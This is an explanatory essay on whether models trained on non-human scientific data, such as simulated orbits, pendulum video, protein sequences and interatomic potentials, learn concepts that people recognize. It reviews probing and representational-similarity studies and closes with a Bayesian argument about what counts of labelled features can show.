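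Iten and colleagues required SciNet to move forward in time by adding a learned amount to each middle neuron, and that amount had to be the same every week. A neuron that stored the direction of Mars from Earth would break this rule, because that direction changes by different amounts from week to week. After training, the two neurons stored linear combinations of φE and φM, the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, and the predictions were off by less than 0.4% of a full circle.

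SciNet arrived at a Sun-centred description without receiving any angles measured from the Sun. But the researchers had required variables that change in a very simple way, which the Earth-centred angles don't. This requirement is reasonable, since physicists often make it, but it didn't come from the data. One of the two Sun-centred angles was also easy to get from the input, because with circular orbits the Sun's direction from Earth is φE plus 180 degrees. SciNet only had to find a replacement for the direction of Mars.

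### Why accuracy doesn't select the variables

Suppose that a state *s* determines both the next state and what an observer sees:

s(next) = F(s), observation = D(s).

Now take any invertible function *g*, meaning one whose input can be recovered from its output, and store z = g(s) instead. The following rules give exactly the same predictions:

z(next) = g(F(g⁻¹(z))), observation = D(g⁻¹(z)).

If a physicist's variables *s* predict the future, so do countless re-encoded versions *z* of them. A training objective that rewards only accurate predictions therefore does not favor *s* over *z*.

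The Earth-centred angles are one such version. The Sun's direction reveals where Earth is on its orbit. A line drawn from there in the direction of Mars crosses Mars's orbit exactly once, because Earth lies inside it, and so reveals where Mars is. The two descriptions contain the same information. To predict next week's sky from the Earth-centred angles, a network could convert them to Sun-centred ones, add the weekly steps and convert back. (With Venus, this would fail. Its orbit lies inside Earth's, so the line can cross it twice, which leaves two possible positions.)

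SciNet's rule excludes the Earth-centred pair but allows many others. Take

u = φE + φM and v = φE − φM.

The sum u = φE + φM and the difference v = φE − φM grow by 10.6 and 3.2 degrees a week, and the original angles can be recovered from them. A network that stores u and v therefore satisfies the rule that each stored variable must change by a constant amount each week, just as one that stores the angles does. This explains why SciNet's neurons held combinations of the angles. The rule also allows some nonlinear combinations. Because the angles grow by 6.9 and 3.7 degrees a week, the quantity 3.7φE − 6.9φM stays constant, so adding any function of it to a stored variable leaves the weekly step unchanged. SciNet's neurons showed no such nonlinearity, perhaps because training tends to find simpler functions first.

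Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, replaced the fixed weekly step with a more flexible rule, a differential equation in which a small network uses the stored variables' current values to compute how fast they change. They trained versions with one to four variables and chose two, the smallest number that avoided a large increase in error. The stored variables were again linear combinations of the Sun-centred angles, and the learned rates of change were constant.

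The result therefore did not require the fixed step. The new network could have represented a varying rate, but a constant is easier to learn, and the network that computed the rates had only two layers of 16 neurons. A preference for simple rules can come from a small network and its training as well as from an explicit requirement.

Li and colleagues also trained their system on the distance *r* between an object and the heavy body attracting it. The stored variables were mixtures of *r* and its rate of change. The two quantities separated only when the researchers also required one variable to be the rate of change of the other. The same requirement separated a quantum particle's wave function from its slope, but it failed on a system with spin, where four quantities stayed mixed.

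### Variables from video

SciNet's inputs were measurements that people had chosen, such as angles and positions. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) started from raw video instead. A first network compressed video frames into a list of numbers from which it could predict the frames that followed. The researchers then estimated how many variables the list could be reduced to, and a second network compressed it to that many.

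The estimate uses distances between data points. If the points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a surface the number grows fourfold, and with four variables it grows sixteenfold. In general,

number of variables ≈ log₂(growth in neighbours when the radius doubles).

The team used a refined version of this idea, the Levina–Bickel method, which uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. For a single pendulum, the method gave an estimate of 2.05 variables, Columbia Engineering reported, and the correct number is 2. For a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first, the estimate was 4.7. The correct number is 4, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm.

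An earlier version of the paper, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), rounds its estimates of the number of variables to even numbers, so 4.7 becomes 4 instead of 5. This rounding makes sense for mechanical systems, where each position comes with a velocity, but it relies on knowledge that didn't come from the video. It also wouldn't suit every system, since a later study by two of the same researchers found that three variables describe the flow of a fluid around a cylinder.

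Identifying the variables was harder than counting them. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Some of the other videos showed systems with no known set of variables. For these, the method gave 8 variables for an inflatable "air dancer", 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for flames in a fireplace.

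The two unmatched variables may be mixtures of known quantities, although they are the closest these experiments come to a concept unfamiliar to humans. The argument about invertible functions implies that four variables that each mix angles and velocities nonlinearly would predict the pendulum perfectly, even if none of them matched a known quantity on its own. To detect this, researchers have to test whether they can calculate the known quantities from all four variables together.

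The variables also differed each time the program restarted, but their number stayed the same, as expected from the argument. Columbia Engineering announced the work as the discovery of "alternative physics", which is an overstatement. Two sets of variables describe the same physics if they can be converted into each other and give the same predictions.

The later study, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (Huang, Cho and Chen, 2024), improved the learned variables by penalizing large jumps from one moment to the next. Without this penalty, the variables often jumped even though the filmed object moved smoothly. The study also required the trajectories to spread out, because training could otherwise shrink the jumps by crowding every state into a tiny region.

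With smooth variables, Huang and colleagues could train another network to give the rate of change at every point. Wherever that rate is zero, the system is at equilibrium, and the decoder can turn the point back into a picture of the pendulum at rest. They also used this network to find the frequency of small swings and to distinguish regular from chaotic motion in the double pendulum. They caution that scientists still need to verify such findings.

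Some properties of a physical system stay the same whichever variables describe it. A pendulum that takes two seconds to swing back and forth still takes two seconds, for example, and a point of rest is still a point of rest. Researchers could therefore extract familiar facts from a model without first working out what its variables represent.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's variables

SciNet and the video networks had to pass all their information through a few neurons, but most large models have no such bottleneck. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested an ordinary transformer with 109 million parameters in the orbit experiments that Posner and colleagues cite. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The model had to predict the next position from a sequence of earlier ones, with each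 coordinate assigned to one of 7,000 bins.

The transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. One step ahead, their average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if the planet were assumed to stay where it is. Newton's laws generated all the data. To apply them, a physicist would work out each system's state, which consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer relies on this state too.

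The inductive bias probe examines how a model generalizes, whereas an ordinary probe reads labels from the model's activations. The researchers invent a small task whose correct answers depend only on the system's state, train a copy of the model on a few examples and record its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with many tasks. A model that relies on the state should give similar predictions for two inputs with similar states, whatever the task. For comparison, the researchers use an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

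In an invented example, inputs A and B come from different orbits at moments when their states match, and C has a different state. The table shows predictions on two tasks.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, task 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Oracle, task 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Transformer, task 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Transformer, task 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The oracle's average squared difference is 0 between A and B and 4 between A and C. For the transformer, these values are reversed, so it groups A with C and does not rely on the state.

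The real experiment had 100 tasks with 100 examples each. Every correct answer was a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state. For pairs of inputs, the researchers plotted the difference between the transformer's predictions against the difference between the oracle's. The points would have fallen on a 45-degree line if the transformer had generalized like the oracle, but they were far from it. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

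A second experiment tested the transformer on gravity directly. The researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them.

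| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to an oracle, so the task was feasible.

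These formulas are evidence that the transformer had no single law of force, rather than that it had learned an unfamiliar theory of gravity. The search program could use only addition, multiplication and four other operations, including sine and cosine. When predictions follow no simple law, such a program still returns the best formula it can find, and that formula changes with the sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had pieced together separate rules of thumb.

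To check whether the set-up was to blame, the researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The results were just as poor. They also gave three large language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the predictions were bad, although the models' training data certainly included Newton's law of gravity. Earlier work by Lemos and others did recover this law from a network trained on orbits, but the network's design already included Newton's laws of motion.

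The probe can also test whether a model relies on a different description from the expected one. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello generalized poorly from the state of the board. Different boards sometimes allow exactly the same next moves, and the models were more likely to treat two boards alike when this was so. A model doesn't need to distinguish such boards to predict legal moves. The models instead used the set of legal next moves, which is coarser than the board but still easy for a person to understand. The researchers had to think of this alternative themselves, because the probe can only compare a model with a description that someone supplies.

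### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied in February 2026 that three design choices had kept Newton's variables from appearing.

One problem was the division of space into bins. The transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so before training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released, using a linear probe to predict each bin's position from its list of numbers. The fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The model had learned roughly where the bins were, but a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, and the model could hardly compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

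In a simpler test with waves in one dimension, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem but creates another. The model predicts many steps ahead by using its own predictions as new input, so small errors build up until the predicted orbit sends the planet into the sun or off into space. Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues solved the problem of accumulating errors by adding random noise to the positions during training, which trains the model to handle imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins at every amount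 of data they tried.

Newton's variables still didn't appear until the researchers changed the context length, the number of past positions that the model can use. With a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt².

Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun of standard mass, and its position is recorded every 0.2 time units. Its previous position was (0.98, −0.20) and its current one is (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20), but it reaches (0.98, 0.20). The difference of 0.04 comes from the sun's pull, an acceleration of 1 multiplied by 0.2². A model that is given only two positions needs the force, or something equivalent, to make this correction. A model that is given 100 positions can instead fit the shape of the whole orbit and predict the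 next position from it.

Linear probes on the activations found this pattern.

| Positions available | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Here, the shape of the ellipse means the lengths of its two axes and a vector that gives its direction and how stretched it is. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a force. The model that lacked a clear representation of Newton's force had therefore learned an older human description of orbits.

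The two descriptions are also connected by an invertible function. In the same units, a planet at distance *r* with speed *v* follows an ellipse whose long half-axis *a* satisfies

1/a = 2/r − v².

If the planet is at distance 1 and moves sideways at speed 1.2, then *a* is 1.79. Conversely, the planet's position and velocity follow from the shape of the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel. This may be why the "wrong" variables still reached about 0.9 in both rows of the table. Both models had much of the information for either description, but each represented one of them more directly.

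It also complicates the interpretation of the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues note that their probe doesn't depend on how a model represents the state, since it only tests whether two inputs share one. This holds for Othello, where two boards are either identical or not. But the orbit tasks were weighted sums of Newton's variables, which can be complicated to express in terms of ellipses. A model that represents orbits as ellipses might therefore score badly even if it had all the information. This probably doesn't entirely explain the original result, given the blurred map of space, but a low score alone doesn't show that a model has no coherent description.

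The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Developers choosing between these models by accuracy alone would have picked Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would work better in situations unlike its training data.

Their version of the problem was easier because all their planets orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues used stars between half and five times the mass of our Sun. A context of two positions would not be enough when the mass varies, because two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of its star's pull. The experiment therefore tested how force depends on distance but not how it depends on mass.

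Liu and colleagues also probed the activations without altering them, so their evidence that the long-context model uses the ellipse is indirect. They found the ellipse because they already knew from Kepler's work which quantities to probe for.

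## Why models and scientists arrive at the same concepts

Kepler worked from observations of the sky and Liu and colleagues' transformer was trained on simulated orbits, yet both represented orbits as ellipses. One explanation for such matches is that some summaries are far more useful than others for predicting the world, so scientists and models both end up using them. Another is that scientists and models often learn from the same records, which people collected and cleaned, so a match partly reflects the shared source.

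If models and scientists arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect the world, the matches should persist when the training data or model design changes, and should include concepts that scientists established without using the training data. If they match because both draw on the same records, the matches should be strongest for concepts that people defined from those records, and models trained on different collections should differ more in the concepts they learn.

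### Summaries that the world makes useful

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the best-known version of the first explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, the information about a system that matters far away from it is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can summarize it, and many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries.

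Wentworth's example is a gas in a sealed container. A complete description would list the position and velocity of every molecule. Collisions soon scramble these details, and after that the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules provide practically all the information that helps predict its behavior. On this view, an alien physicist with different senses would need the same three numbers.

To make the idea exact, Wentworth defines a natural latent as a hidden quantity that meets two conditions. First, once you know it, knowing one part of the system barely helps you predict the others. Second, you can estimate it from any one part. Suppose you roll a loaded die 2,000 times and split the rolls into two halves. The first half helps you predict the second only because it reveals how the die is loaded, and either half is long enough to reveal that, so the loading meets both conditions.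 The exact order of the rolls in the first half fails the second condition, because you can't recover it from the other half.

A protein helix is a plausible candidate for a concept that both models and scientists would arrive at. A biologist can recognize a helix from any one of its turns, and once they know that a stretch is helical, the exact position of the atoms in one turn adds little information about a turn further along.

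A learner without such summaries would have to track every molecule or memorize an answer for every situation. The hypothesis therefore predicts that capable models with limited memory and data will use these summaries.

Critics object that a summary's usefulness depends on the learner as well as the world. For example, a program might be able to turn each of a board's 36 squares black or white. If it earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, it needs the concept "top half". If it earns points for a black centre and a white rim, it needs "centre" instead, even though the board and the memory limit are the same. Defenders reply that if two programs with these different goals shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves and would need both concepts. They also expect a learner with a narrow goal to use only some of the natural summaries. What protein models learn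 similarly depends on the task, since training Lu and colleagues' model to fold proteins made it much better at reporting distances between residues.

Another objection is that the usefulness of a concept depends on scale. Energy and volume summarize a gas only for someone who doesn't care about single molecules, and physicists use different theories at different scales, though these theories don't always fit together. A model trained on how proteins move from one moment to the next might therefore need concepts that do little to describe their sequences or average shapes.

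### Convergence under shared pressures

A 2026 post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, accepts that learners often converge on the same concepts but doesn't treat this as evidence that those concepts belong to the world. It compares concepts to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs look alike because they all had to swim fast through water. Squid live in the same water but have no backbone, and their bodies are very different. Likewise, according to the post, learners should converge when they have similar data, similar pressures and a limited range of solutions, and the result should depend on details of their design.

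Image classifiers agree with people on ordinary photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, and most of the changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline, so that the white of the cloud looked like snow. The human-like concept therefore depended on the choice to use several resolutions as well as on the photographs.

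One commenter on the post objected that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. If so, the two hypotheses lead to much the same predictions. Another commenter pointed out that clusters depend on the measurements used. For example, colours that are close together when described by red, green and blue can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. The reply was that definitions based on information avoid this problem, because re-encoding the data leaves them unchanged. For the same reason, they can't be used to predict which encoding a model will use, a limitation that the re-encoded orbits also showed.

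On either hypothesis, a match means more when the model and the scientists have less in common. Biologists can draw on laboratory experiments, chemistry and evolutionary theory, whereas a protein language model has only amino acid sequences. A concept that both arrive at would be impressive, unless the biologists also derived it from sequences.

### A protein family summarized twice

Biologists identified protein families largely from amino acid sequences. Curators typically start with a few sequences they trust to be related, align them so that corresponding residues share a column, and count the amino acids in each column. The resulting table of frequencies is called a profile.

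Take the phosphate-binding motif from earlier: G, any four residues, G, K, and then S or T. Suppose that a family has ten known members, all with this motif, and that the last residue is S in six of them and T in four. To decide whether a new sequence belongs, a program compares the profile with how common each amino acid is in general:

score = Σ log₂(share in the column / general share).

If each amino acid makes up 5% of residues overall, an S in the last column adds log₂(0.60 / 0.05) = 3.6 to the score, and a T adds 3.0. The three residues that never vary add 4.3 each. A sequence with the full motif ending in S gets 16.6 from these four positions. Real programs also allow for gaps and for amino acids that the known members lack. Sequences that score above a threshold join the family, and curators can rebuild the profile with them included.

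Now hide the last residue of the motif and ask a protein language model to predict it. If the model can recognize the family but knows nothing else that helps, its average loss is

loss = −0.6 · ln q(S) − 0.4 · ln q(T),

where *q* is the probability that it gives each amino acid. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q(S) is 0.6 and q(T) is 0.4. These are the numbers in the curators' profile. A model that gave all twenty amino acids the same probability would have a loss of 3.00. Masked prediction therefore rewards a model for recognizing the family from the rest of the sequence and for learning the family's column frequencies.

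Training can also reward finer distinctions than the curators made. If the members with S and those with T form two subfamilies that differ elsewhere in the chain, a model that distinguishes them can reduce the loss almost to zero. This may be one reason so many features are narrower than the database labels.

The profile and the model also depend on the same choices about data. Suppose that five of the six sequences with S are near-copies from strains of one heavily studied bacterium. If a database keeps only one of those five, it has two sequences with S and four with T. The share of S then drops from 60% to 33% in both the profile and the model's best prediction, although the proteins haven't changed. Such choices are routine. ESM-2, for example, was trained on UniRef50, which groups similar sequences into clusters.

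When a feature matches a family label, the model and the curators may both have summarized the same dataset. The family is still real, because its members share an ancestor, but the match is weak evidence that a learner with different data would need the same concept. The same limit applies to matches with the many motifs that biologists found by comparing sequences, and to the tree of life in Evo 2, because biologists built that tree from the same kind of DNA that the model learned from.

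### Concepts that came from measurement

Linus Pauling and colleagues proposed the main protein helix in 1951, before anyone had determined the complete sequence of any protein. They worked from the bond lengths and angles of small molecules. By 1960, X-ray measurements had shown such helices in myoglobin. Scientists also identify contacts from the measured positions of atoms.

When a linear probe finds helices in a model trained only on sequences, scientists and the model have arrived at the same distinction from different kinds of evidence. The link is probably physical, because a mutation that disrupts a helix or a contact often damages the protein, and natural selection then removes the mutation. Chance or shared curation is a much less convincing explanation for this agreement than for agreement on protein families.

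Concepts thus differ in how much a match can show.

| Concept | How scientists established it | Independence from the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Protein family | Mainly by comparing sequences | Low |
| Short motif | Often by comparing sequences, sometimes with experiments | Low to moderate |
| Exon | Largely by matching RNA messages to DNA | Moderate |
| Helix, strand or contact | By measuring or calculating the positions of atoms | High |
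| Sun-centred planetary angles | Through astronomy | None in SciNet's case, since the researchers simulated its data from them |

Even for contacts, the independence is incomplete. ESM-2 seems to rely on stored pairings of residues, which biologists had already extracted from aligned sequences, so the model's pairings may come from the same source. Measurements also show that these pairings agree with physical distance in most natural proteins, which neither curators nor model developers could have arranged. Structural labels taken from AlphaFold's predictions are less independent than measured ones because AlphaFold uses aligned sequences.

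A cleaner test would be to train a model on artificial sequences that a laboratory had selected only for their ability to fold. These sequences would have no natural ancestry or history of curation, so if helices and contacts still appeared in the model, shared records could not explain them.

### Comparing scientific models with each other

Researchers can also test the two explanations by comparing models trained on different kinds of data. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024, predicts that such models become more alike as they improve, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. Its original evidence came from language and vision models trained on text and photographs that people produced, so scientific models are a more demanding test.

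Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some read molecules as text strings and others as atoms in three-dimensional space. Some processed protein sequences, some protein structures, and a few were general language models. The researchers ran up to 50,000 molecules, materials or proteins through each model and checked whether two models agreed on which inputs are alike. They used the score

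Align(K, L) / √(Align(K, K) · Align(L, L)), with Align(K, L) = Σ α(i, j) · K(i, j) · L(i, j).

K(i, j) and L(i, j) measure how similar inputs *i* and *j* are in the first and second model, relative to the average. The factor α(i, j) is 1 if *j* is among the 25 nearest neighbours of *i* in both models, and 0 otherwise. A small example uses two neighbours instead of 25 and sets all similarities to 1. If protein A's neighbours are B and C in one model but B and D in the other, only the pair A–B is counted, because B is A's only neighbour in both. The score for A's pairs alone is then 1 / √(2 · 2) = 0.5.

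Models that read text strings agreed with models that read atomic coordinates more than language and vision models agreed with each other in earlier work. Protein sequence and structure models agreed almost twice as much as the best such pairs for small molecules. An earlier workshop abstract of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, based on 49 models, more cautiously calls the agreement across data types "modest" for molecules and materials.

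Many of the 59 models were interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. The better these models predicted energies, the more their representations resembled those of the best model. On familiar materials, however, training data affected this resemblance more than architecture did, as the shared-records explanation predicts. For example, an eSEN model resembled EquiformerV2, which has a different design but was trained on the same dataset, more than it resembled another eSEN trained on different data. MACE-OFF was one exception to the convergence. It predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules differently from the other strong models.

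Shared ancestry may explain the strong agreement among protein models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that among 50,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of measured structures, a protein's 25 nearest neighbours may be its close relatives. If the sample contained 26 near-identical versions of one enzyme, any two models that place near-identical inputs together would agree perfectly on the nearest neighbours of all 26, whatever else they had learned. Shi and colleagues suggest comparing each model with a simple measure of sequence identity to see how much of the agreement is left.

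They also note that the trend towards the best interatomic potential has not been corrected for chance agreement, which can rise from model to model. For example, if a raw score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 while the chance level rose from 0.05 to 0.20, the excess over chance would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. The trend may remain after such a correction, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### The periodic table, and disagreement about details

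Interatomic potentials also allow a comparison with an old human concept. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, examined seven of these models. They couldn't compare the activations directly because some models use 128 numbers per atom and others use 256, so they described each atom by its similarity to a set of reference atoms, usually 100, within the same model.

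In all seven models, elements from the same column of the periodic table ended up close together, and fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine formed a smooth sequence. An untrained model showed no such pattern. The input identifies each element but not its column. Chemists worked out the columns in the 19th century from how elements react, long before anyone could run the quantum calculations that supply the models' training data. This is good evidence that the world's structure helps explain the shared concepts, although the seven models learned from overlapping kinds of materials.

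The models agreed much more on broad chemical groups than on subtle distinctions. The three MACE models, which share a design, scored above 0.86 on overall arrangement, but no two of the seven models shared more than 38% of their atoms' nearest neighbours. The conversion to reference atoms explains part of the low overlap, because the overlap was higher before the conversion. Li and Walsh also compared how the models represent the difference between two crystal forms of titanium dioxide. The direction of this difference in MACE-large had a similarity of only 0.14 to 0.47 with its direction in the other models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

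Other comparisons find larger differences. In *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate one model's activations from another's with a linear formula. Across four models, the average error was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is perfect, which leaves roughly 44% of the variance unexplained. Using separate formulas for small neighbourhoods of similar atoms reduced the error to 0.37. Chorna and colleagues don't find the differences surprising, since a model could store the energy as one feature and use the others for unrelated information. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), the models ORB v2 and MACE predicted some properties about equally well, although their activations had a similarity below 0.4.

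Edamadaka and colleagues found strong agreement between MACE and some Orb-v3 models, but Li and Walsh found almost no overlap in nearest neighbours between the two families. The first study averaged activations over all atoms in a structure, while the second compared single atoms and used different materials. Shi and colleagues recommend applying both measures to the same samples before drawing conclusions.

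### Agreement between models and agreement with people

None of these similarity scores uses human labels, so two models could group proteins by a property that no biologist has named and still receive a perfect score. All the models could therefore converge, in this sense, on concepts that people don't recognize.

Low agreement can also be misleading, because two models can store the same properties at different magnitudes. For example, both might store a protein's position on some scale of family resemblance and its helix content, but one multiplies the first by 10 and the other multiplies the second by 10.

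| Protein | Family scale | Helix content | Distance from P, family stretched | Distance from P, helix stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

P's nearest neighbour is Q in one model and R in the other, but a linear probe could read both properties perfectly from either model.

Agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that models share a structure from the claim that this structure represents the world accurately. Edamadaka and colleagues found that most of the materials models performed badly on large molecules unlike their training data. Yet by global measures these models resembled each other more on those molecules than on familiar materials, because they had all lost much the same information.

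In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models on images and spectra of galaxies and found that models with more capacity generally agreed more about which galaxies are similar. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) tested 36 models more strictly, by checking whether a formula that predicts a physical quantity from the activations for one sky survey also works for another. Agreement about which galaxies are similar didn't mean that these formulas carried over between surveys, and it didn't identify the layers that predicted physical quantities best.

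Models that agree more with each other sometimes also agree more with people. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) studied models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. As the models became more alike, a set of established EEG markers became easier to read from them. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), vision models that better matched people's brain responses to photographs also matched each other better. Researchers could make that comparison because people perceive photographs much as they perceive the world. People have no comparable response to a string of amino acids, so researchers can compare a protein model with people only through scientists' labels and measurements.

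## Whether the findings answer the worry

The worry about non-human training data amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Training data shapes a model's concepts.
2. Strings of amino acids, DNA and raw physical measurements are unlike anything people perceive.
3. A model trained on such data will therefore have concepts unlike human ones.
4. People can't understand concepts unlike their own.

If every step holds, looking inside such a model won't help anyone understand it.

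Finding familiar concepts inside a model undercuts this argument if it makes one of the argument's steps less likely, but not if researchers would have found those concepts whether or not the worry was justified. Suppose someone fears that the books in an abandoned library are in an unknown language, and a visitor who reads only English comes out with fifty English books. This disproves the fear that no book is readable. But the visitor could have found fifty English books just as easily if half the books were unreadable, so the find is little evidence against the fear that many are.

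Step 3 has the same ambiguity. It may mean that all of a model's concepts are unlike human ones, or only that many are.

### New senses and new concepts

Step 1 is true but incomplete. Interatomic potentials trained on the same dataset resembled each other even when their designs differed, which supports the step. But in the orbit experiments, changing only the number of past positions a transformer could use shifted what it learned from Newton's variables towards Kepler's. So strange data doesn't guarantee strange concepts, because a model's design and task also affect what it learns.

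Step 2 is also true, but it concerns perception, whereas step 3 concerns concepts. A thermal camera detects radiation that no eye can see, but a user who finds a warm pipe behind a wall with it already had the concept of a warm pipe.

The reverse also happens. Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, some of which people can see. Johannes Rydberg's formula describes them:

1/λ = R · (1/n² − 1/m²),

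where λ is the wavelength, R is a constant, and *n* and *m* are whole numbers. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 3, it gives 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. The formula fits the lines without explaining them. As the philosopher Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, recounts, Niels Bohr later credited it with a major influence on his model of the atom, whose concepts Rydberg had not known.

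| | Familiar concept | Concept new to people at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary sight** | A dog in a photograph | Energy levels in the atom, from the visible lines of hydrogen |
| **Instruments** | A warm pipe, from a thermal camera | The protein helix, from measurements of small molecules |

Training on DNA or protein sequences puts a model in the bottom row but doesn't determine its column. People formed the concepts of a helix in a protein and an exon in a gene without perceiving either one. They used instruments and theory, and their data were about as far from everyday experience as a model's training sequences.

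The findings undercut the worry insofar as it relies on step 3 always following from step 2. If unfamiliar data always produced unfamiliar concepts, no protein model would distinguish helices from strands, but several do. The helix is a good counterexample because scientists established it without using the sequences that the models learn from.

"Familiar" here means familiar to specialists. Simon and Zou note that biological features take domain expertise to interpret, which makes them harder to evaluate than features of language or images. To most people, the Nudix box is no more familiar than a concept that a network had invented. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines human concepts broadly, requiring only that at least one person uses the concept and can communicate effectively about it. The Nudix box meets this definition. Freiesleben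 adds that the set of human concepts changes over time. "Smartphone" was not one a century ago, and the hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody understands today.

This definition works better for a philosophical argument than for oversight. Someone checking a model needs access to specialists, and may not get it if only three people in the world understand a concept.

### What a long list of labelled features can show

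With the universal claim ruled out, two possibilities remain. People may share nearly all of a model's concepts, or they may share some while many others are alien. A count of labelled features does little to distinguish these possibilities, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, each representing one concept. If nearly all the concepts are shared, 9,500 are familiar to biologists. If many are alien, only 4,000 are familiar, and if all are alien, none are. These three hypotheses are equally likely before anyone looks. Researchers then report that at least 1,000 features match a label in a database.

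The labels need to match only about 11% of the familiar features to produce this result if nearly all concepts are shared, and 25% if many are alien. Even incomplete databases can easily reach either figure, so we assign the result probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 in these two cases. If all concepts are alien, 1,000 matches could only be accidental, so we assign a probability of 0.01. Bayes' rule divides each of these numbers by their sum, 1.89.

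| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all shared | 33.3% | 0.98 | 51.9% |
| Some shared, many alien | 33.3% | 0.90 | 47.6% |
| All alien | 33.3% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The result nearly rules out the last hypothesis and leaves the other two about equally likely. The list of features is therefore evidence against the worry that all of a model's concepts are unrecognizable to humans, but it doesn't address the worry that the remaining ones are.

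An exact count would help only if someone knew what share of the familiar features get labels. Two thousand matches could mean that nearly all concepts are shared and 21% of the familiar features get labels, or that many concepts are alien and 50% do, and both are believable. The rule for assigning labels matters at least as much, since Lu and colleagues labelled 13.7% of RumiFold's features, while every ESMC feature that Hu and colleagues used came with a description.

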